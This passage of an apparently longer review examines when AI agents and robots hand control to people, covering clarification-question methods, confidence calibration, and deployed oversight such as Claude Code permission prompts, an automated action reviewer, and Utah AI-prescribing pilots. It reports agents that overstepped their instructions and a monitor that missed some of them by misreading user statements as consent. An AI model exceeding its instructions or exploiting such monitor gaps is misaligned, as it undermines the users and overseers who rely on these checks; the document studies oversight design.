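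*INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network to decide when a robot should request help, based on the probabilities behind the robot's actions. It counts a request as correct if the robot is making no progress or later fails. The target is again T, and the method does not estimate M.

### Taking control back

While the mentor is in control, the agent can compare its proposed action with the mentor's. ThriftyDAgger's robot takes control back when the two are similar and its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This is much stricter than the threshold for handing over control, and the gap keeps control from passing rapidly back and forth.

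Longer interventions take more of the mentor's time but mean fewer interruptions. Hoque and colleagues define the mentor's burden as the number of interventions times the sum of the time lost in switching and the steps per intervention. In training, their method, ThriftyDAgger, needed 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful run, while an older method, SafeDAgger, needed 3.89 interventions but only 19.8 actions. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if the time lost in switching is more than about eight steps per intervention.

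*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) separately calibrates when a robot hands control to a person and when it takes control back. The system compares the robot's view and its planned movement with stored recordings of successful runs. It hands over control when either comparison falls among the worst 5% from held-out demonstrations twice in a row. It takes control back only after both comparisons stay out of the worst 30% twice in a row. Because the person may have finished part of the task, the system searches all stages of the recordings when deciding whether to take control back, not only the stage where the robot had trouble.

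Tang and Zhi tested the hand-overs on a robot opening a box. They did ten runs in which they moved the box by 5 centimetres and ten runs without a disturbance. They compared their system with LazyDAgger, which measures disagreement between robot and person, and RND-DAgger, which uses one novelty threshold for hand-overs in both directions.

| Method | Failures that led to a hand-over | Control returned after recovery | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
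|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait before return | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait before return | 80% | 75% | 90% |

LazyDAgger kept the person in control because the robot's proposals still differed from the person's actions during recovery. This was a small test on one task, and Tang and Zhi adapted the older methods themselves. Across seven tasks, two rounds of retraining on the interventions raised the robots' average unassisted success rate from 31% to 80%. When people decided when to switch control, the rate reached 69% and the operators spent more time.

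Some recent systems hand control to another model instead of a person. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy calls a stronger model if four of its last five help scores are above a threshold, or immediately if one score is very high. The policy must wait between ordinary calls, and the stronger model decides when to return control. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the model that takes over can act for only a limited number of steps. Before returning control, it moves the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, then checks that the robot makes progress. This leaves the agent in a state it can handle, which matters as much for V(s′) as when it regains control.

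### Simulated mentors and cheap failures

Most of these mentors are far more convenient than people. YRC-Bench's mentors don't get tired or need time to understand the situation, and the penalty for asking them stays the same throughout a run. They are also good at the test tasks by design, so an agent rarely does worse by deferring to a mentor that knows no more than it does.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses a wider range of mentors, from a nearly optimal controller for water tanks to a weak one for flying an aircraft. One method estimates the value of the agent's own action and of the mentor's, then takes the action with the higher estimate. This is the comparison of T with M, without a penalty for asking, but it requires the mentor to propose an action at every step.

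A policy for asking for help can work with a human mentor even if it was trained with a simulated one. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion (2023) trained a navigation robot's asking policy with a route planner as the mentor. In simulated homes, the robot's success rate rose from 52% to 91% when the planner acted in 30% of steps. In a simulated university building, the robot succeeded less than 10% of the time alone, but 93% of the time when a person acted in 23% of steps. Only one person took part in this test, and they already knew the building.

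Failures in these experiments also have minor consequences. When the novice falls into lava in one of YRC-Bench's mazes, it loses the rest of that run's reward and starts again. This may help explain why random querying did so well. Suppose a run has ten dangerous steps, and the agent has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each. An agent that asks a perfect mentor at random half the time survives 60% of runs, compared with 35% if it never asks. That could be a good average score in a game where each request for help carries a large penalty. For a surgical robot, a 40% chance of a fatal mistake would be unacceptable, which is why the formal bounds on asking for help multiply survival chances instead of averaging rewards.

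## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the robots in these simulations could only carry on or hand over control. A language-model agent can also ask a question, which complicates the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer from that sentence alone, because more training wouldn't help it work out which release date the user wants, but it becomes reducible if the chatbot can ask "In which country?" Kirchhof and colleagues are extending to chatbots an argument by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the two labels only record which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

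A rule that the agent should ask when its uncertainty is reducible is circular, because the uncertainty counts as reducible only if the agent is going to ask. The value of information avoids this problem because it does not depend on how anyone classifies the uncertainty.

Questions like the one about Harry Potter are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches. They accept that the classical terms are still useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples a model should learn from.

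### Estimating the value of a question by prompting

Dong and colleagues estimate each term of the value-of-information formula by prompting a language model. The model first assigns a probability to every possible intent or condition, such as each of 15 diseases. It then drafts several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how the user would answer each one if a given possibility were true. It adds each hypothetical answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking.

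The researchers tested the value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains: guessing which of 100 animals the user had in mind, diagnosing a patient, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from an instruction with details removed. They compared it with four alternatives: asking no questions, asking a fixed number, letting the model decide when it was ready, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

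One test combined the animal game, where a right answer earned 1 unit, with diagnosis, where it earned 10. The scores correspond to the units earned from ten animal games plus one diagnosis, minus the penalty for all the questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The accuracy figures for the value-of-information method come from the run with the lower penalty.

| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
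|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| 10 questions | 60% | 78% | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| 20 questions (10 for a diagnosis) | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Asking 20 questions scored slightly higher when the penalty per question was low, but much lower when it was high. The value-of-information method did well at both penalty levels without any tuning. Of the thresholds in the published results, 90% was the highest and performed best, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

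The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question increased. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative at a penalty of 0.05, but 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. The agent probably overestimated how much the answers would help, since an agent with accurate beliefs wouldn't keep asking questions that left it worse off on average.

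One pair of conversations shows how the stakes can affect when an agent stops asking questions. In the diagnosis, the value-of-information agent was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. A confidence threshold would have stopped it there with the wrong answer, but it estimated that the answer to another question was worth 0.70 units, kept asking, and settled on constipation after 13 questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, although it was only 55% sure.

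A simpler rule based on expected loss alone might also have separated these cases. A 10% chance of losing 10 units gives an expected loss of 1, while a 45% chance of losing 1 unit gives 0.45. Dong and colleagues didn't test this rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from predicting the answers and how much from taking the stakes into account.

### Open-ended requests and later corrections

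Unlike the animal game, most requests don't come with a list of possible answers. The assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues uses a language model to propose several interpretations of a request and score how well each fits the conversation. For each interpretation, it then simulates how the user would reply to each candidate question.

The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions and scored correctness from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, direct answers scored 0.49, and a version that had seen the reference answer scored only 0.62, which left little room for improvement. They compared the value of information with two rules based on uncertainty. One weighed the expected fall in uncertainty against the length of the messages. Under the other, the agent asked questions until entropy fell below a threshold. The table gives each method's most accurate setting when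 the user could correct a wrong answer.

| Rule for asking | Correctness | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| Expected fall in uncertainty | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| Entropy threshold | 0.54 | 11.9 |

The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions rather than better answers. Only the value-of-information assistant needed less help in total when users could make corrections, because it could leave some ambiguities for them to fix.

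The gains were larger in simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When the assistant could learn from examples of other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44%. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked about one eleventh as many questions.

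More reasoning didn't lead models to ask when they should. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing an answer rather than considering whether the user might have meant something else.

An agent can sometimes avoid the choice by answering every reading of a question. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. Its answers of this kind outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. An agent that has to book one flight can't cover every reading.

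### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) splits uncertainty by its source. At each step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is that its next action will help and how incomplete it thinks the user's request is. If the second rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. A single confidence score can't distinguish a hard task from a vague one, and only the vague one calls for asking the user.

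Matsnev tested this with five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks. Half of the requests left out a necessary detail, such as a shirt's colour or where to put a mug. Two other prompts asked for a single confidence score, and one also kept earlier scores in the agent's history.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. On the household tasks, splitting the uncertainty raised average F1 by 73% over the plain single score and by 36% over the single score with a history. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last row shows the score an agent would get by asking every time.

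| Prompt | Household F1 | Household accuracy | Shopping F1 | Shopping accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Single score with history | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Two scores | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The F1 gain on household tasks is less impressive than it looks, since always asking would achieve about the same F1. Accuracy is more informative here because it also counts correct decisions not to ask when the request is complete, and the two scores did improve it. On shopping tasks, the two scores were no better than random guessing, perhaps because some of the "complete" requests still left real choices open.

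The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting uncertainty. The prompt with two scores described what an incomplete request looks like and specified when the agent had to ask, while the other prompts contained only a general sentence about seeking clarification. A single-score prompt with the same instructions might have narrowed the gap.

Reporting the extra number also reduced average task success across all the benchmarks, from 28.6% with the plain single score to 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered F1 on household tasks from 0.68 to 0.50.

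### How well stated confidence predicts failure

Every method so far relies on a model's self-reported numbers. Lin and colleagues tested such numbers by having agents estimate, at each step of a task, their chance of succeeding. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required looking up several facts. Its estimates were higher for a successful run than for a failed one 59.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A predictor based only on the number of steps the agent had taken scored 56.2%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

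The estimates also drifted, from an average of 17 percentage points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly cancel when averaged over a whole run, so a designer who checked only that average would miss the late overconfidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen (71.7% versus 65.7%) but wasn't better calibrated. Although its estimates ranked runs better than the step count did, they were too high at every step, by about 25 points early in a run, which could lead the agent to keep cases it should hand over. On a set of household tasks, the step count was the more useful predictor.

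### Training models to ask

Prompted models may also ask in the wrong cases. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables. An ambiguous question might leave out the year of the amount requested. When a prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so for about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

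Li and colleagues then trained the model with two extra rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The other rewards the model for asking about ambiguous questions and penalises it for failing to ask about them or for asking about clear ones. After training, the model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. But only 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so about six in ten of its requests for clarification would still be unnecessary. The training also requires labels that identify the ambiguous questions, which ordinary conversation logs don't contain.

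*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to monitor a customer-service agent. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, this model can ask the user a question if the result suggests that something is missing. The model's reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. Across five agent models, adding this model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

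The choice of reward clearly affected success. In a test with one agent, success averaged 15.4% without clarification and 17.8% with this reward. With a reward for questions that another language model rated highly, the clarifier asked more than twice as many questions, and success fell to 13.2%. A well-phrased question may not produce the information the agent needs.

### Sorting doubts by who can resolve them

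These experiments suggest that it is more practical for an agent to divide its uncertainty by who or what could resolve it. The user may know what they meant, a search may supply a missing fact, and a stronger system may manage a step the agent can't, but some uncertainty can't be resolved at all.

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure of the right action in two cases. In the first, the user has asked it to move "the meeting with Sam", and there are two such meetings. In the second, the assistant knows which meeting to move but not whether the client's office is open on Friday. The expected loss may be the same in both cases, and both doubts are reducible if the assistant can seek more information. But the user can probably resolve only the first, while the client's website may resolve the second. Sorting doubts by who or what can resolve them gives the agent a rough idea of each mentor's expected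 loss, M, which the classical split leaves out.

This split can't replace the value of information, because it leaves out the stakes. Matsnev's agent asks a question whenever its doubt about the request reaches 0.5, regardless of whether a wrong guess would mean the wrong shirt or the wrong medicine. These experiments also don't compare this split with the classical one on the same tasks, so the case for the new split rests mainly on the argument about M.

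Overconfidence is a problem for either split. With two scores, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests. An agent that hasn't noticed a second reading of a request has no uncertainty to split. The customer-service clarifier partly avoids this because a failed search can reveal a gap the agent missed. But the agent gets that evidence only after it has acted, which may be too late if the action can't be undone.

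Simulated users may make asking look more useful than it is in practice, because they usually know exactly what they want. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an incomplete task revealed the full instruction, so a vague question worked as well as a precise one. Deng and colleagues found that a simulated user who is too helpful lets the clarifier earn its reward with generic questions, so they trained the clarifier with a simulated user who gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

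Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a real user may not know the answer. If a useful answer would gain 3 units and asking loses 0.5, the agent should ask only if the user has more than a one-in-six chance of knowing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a simulated user who gave non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to 20% of questions. Their method kept its advantage, although it did not account for such replies. But the non-answers came at random, whereas a real user's ignorance may be concentrated in the cases where the agent most needs help.

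The simulated user's judgment of whether an answer was satisfactory matched people's in 72 of 89 conversations. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users may need less clarification than these experiments suggest.

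## What triggers a hand-over in deployed systems

Real users are less cooperative than simulated ones, so records of deployed agents are a useful check on these experiments. These records can show how often an agent stops and usually why, but rarely whether stopping was right, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the agent had continued.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder.

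Claude rated how complex each task was, because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Their examples of tasks range from editing a line of code to writing a compiler. Claude may have rated some tasks as harder because the agent asked several questions, which would exaggerate the link between complexity and asking questions.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent with no such sense could produce the same pattern. If it stopped at random after 1% of its actions, it would stop at least once in about 5% of simple tasks that take 5 actions and 11% of complex tasks that take 12.

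Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
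| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Choices of approach, vague requests, approvals and missing access account for 71% of the stops. In these cases the agent needs the user's preferences, intentions, authority or access, which better programming knowledge would rarely supply. Most hand-overs in this record therefore seem to happen because the user has something the agent lacks, even when the user is the weaker programmer.

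The agent probably should have asked in some of the 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections. But the record doesn't include cases where neither side stopped and the work turned out wrong, so it can't be used to count the hand-overs the agent missed.

Users also change how they supervise the agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for a user, and these users move from approver towards observer. The mentor then partly decides when the agent hands over, which works only if the mentor is watching. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but at the peak in January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

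### Permission prompts and automated checks

A permission prompt depends on the type of action, regardless of how sure the agent is. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the agent by default needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started.

Users approve nearly all of these prompts, and the paid testers described earlier missed most of the dangerous ones. Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Prompting too often may therefore lead users to disable the prompts.

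In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check of Claude Code's actions the default on most of its plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. Searches and file reads run without it, and so do edits inside the project, because the user can review those later. A second model reviews every other action before it runs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer alternative. The decision passes to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

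The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses the researchers examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A more accurate forecast of the action's effects wouldn't have prevented this error.

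The same check also reviewed the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, and blocked 937 of them.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the system had sent the testers the 116 commands that the check allowed, they would have caught only six more. The testers had very little to add, however uncertain the check might have been. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

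In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar check in Cursor, another coding tool. Their reviewing model is more lenient when less is at stake. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tried rules based on a track record. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*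 instead describes the second stage as covering the next 500 or so patients.

Other triggers apply throughout. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The app scores the severity of each patient's acne from photographs, so this fixed rule presumably still relies on the AI's judgement. Patients who aren't improving at their weekly check-ins also move to a clinician.

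The first stage's 100 patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system made a harmful mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such mistake in the first stage. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance would be about 10%, rising to 39% by the 500th patient. The company says it had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, which may have caught some of the rare mistakes. Limiting the system to mild cases and skin treatments also makes any remaining mistakes less serious.

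An older pilot in Utah includes an assessment of the hand-overs themselves, which the coding records lack. Since January 2026, a system built by Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months, when physicians reviewed every case. Per 1,000 requests, the results were as follows.

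| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The system handed over 280 requests, including 193 (75%) of the 258 that needed more attention by the physicians' standard. Handing over 280 requests at random would have caught about 72 of those 258. The system was therefore fairly good at choosing which cases to hand over, although 87 of its hand-overs were unnecessary.

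Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. By that measure, the system caught about 90% of the requests that needed attention. But the reported second review covered only disputed renewals, so it could only improve the system's results. The sample was small, and the first reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't notice what it had failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review.

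According to the technology site DevStyler, the system can leave the first stage only after physicians agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and then on 99% of the next 1,000. Agreement of 91% or 97% would not be enough. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. If so, a physician in the system's place would probably miss the target too.

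### Predictability, auditing and the mentor's time

Fixed rules are easier to predict than a model's judgment. A user can know in advance that a rule will make an agent ask before it runs a command, but not whether a reviewing model will allow a particular command. Gomes and McPeak found that their reviewing model could allow an action in six runs and block it in four, and they treated such cases as a sign that the model's instructions were too vague.

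The type of an action can be a poor guide to its effects. A command that runs a script may be harmless or disastrous depending on the script, so a rule covering all such commands either triggers hand-overs for many harmless ones or lets some dangerous ones through.

Fixed rules are also easier to audit. An auditor can check whether an agent followed one with only the rule and a log of what the agent did. With a rule based on uncertainty, the auditor also needs the agent's score at the time and the threshold then in force. Even then, a single case can't show whether a score of 80% was right. When the licensing board asked Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, officials could reply that a physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). A claim that the system asked when it was unsure would have been much harder to verify.

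An agent can follow its hand-over rule and still make bad decisions, so an audit also has to cover the cases it kept. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports of how often physicians agreed with the system's approvals and, separately, with its denials. Reviewing a random sample later, as suggested earlier for an overconfident agent, can serve the same purpose with less work.

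A track record applies only to the version of a system on which it was measured. In TechTarget, the Stanford health-policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that companies may substantially change a tool after regulators accept it. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, given how many hand-overs were overcautious. This would reduce unnecessary hand-overs, but the system could also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians thought it was right to hand over. The agreement rate measured at the old setting would no longer apply.

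Where the designer draws the line affects how much of the mentor's time a rule takes more than whether the rule is fixed. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. A rule that required approval only for those would interrupt someone eight times in every 1,000 actions, while Doctronic's system handed over 280 of every 1,000 requests. The two kinds of work differ, but the figures show that a fixed rule can interrupt people less often than a case-by-case one. The staged reviews in Utah take most of the physicians' time at the start, when the evidence about the system is weakest. The reviews don't increase if cases later become harder, whereas hand-overs based on uncertainty would, provided the agent detected the change.

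Organizations disagree about whether regulators should require human approval for every decision. The American College of Physicians has told Utah's licensing board that it is concerned by any proposal to let AI renew prescriptions without a physician reviewing the decision at the time. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in the outcome, advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. It argues that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and step in.

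The two positions concern different mentors. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the renewals and 31% of the hand-overs, which suggests they were reading the cases. Claude Code's users rarely turn down a permission request, which could mean that they approve out of habit or that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. A regulator who wants to know which would have to test the reviewers, for instance by inserting a few decisions known to be bad and counting how many they catch.
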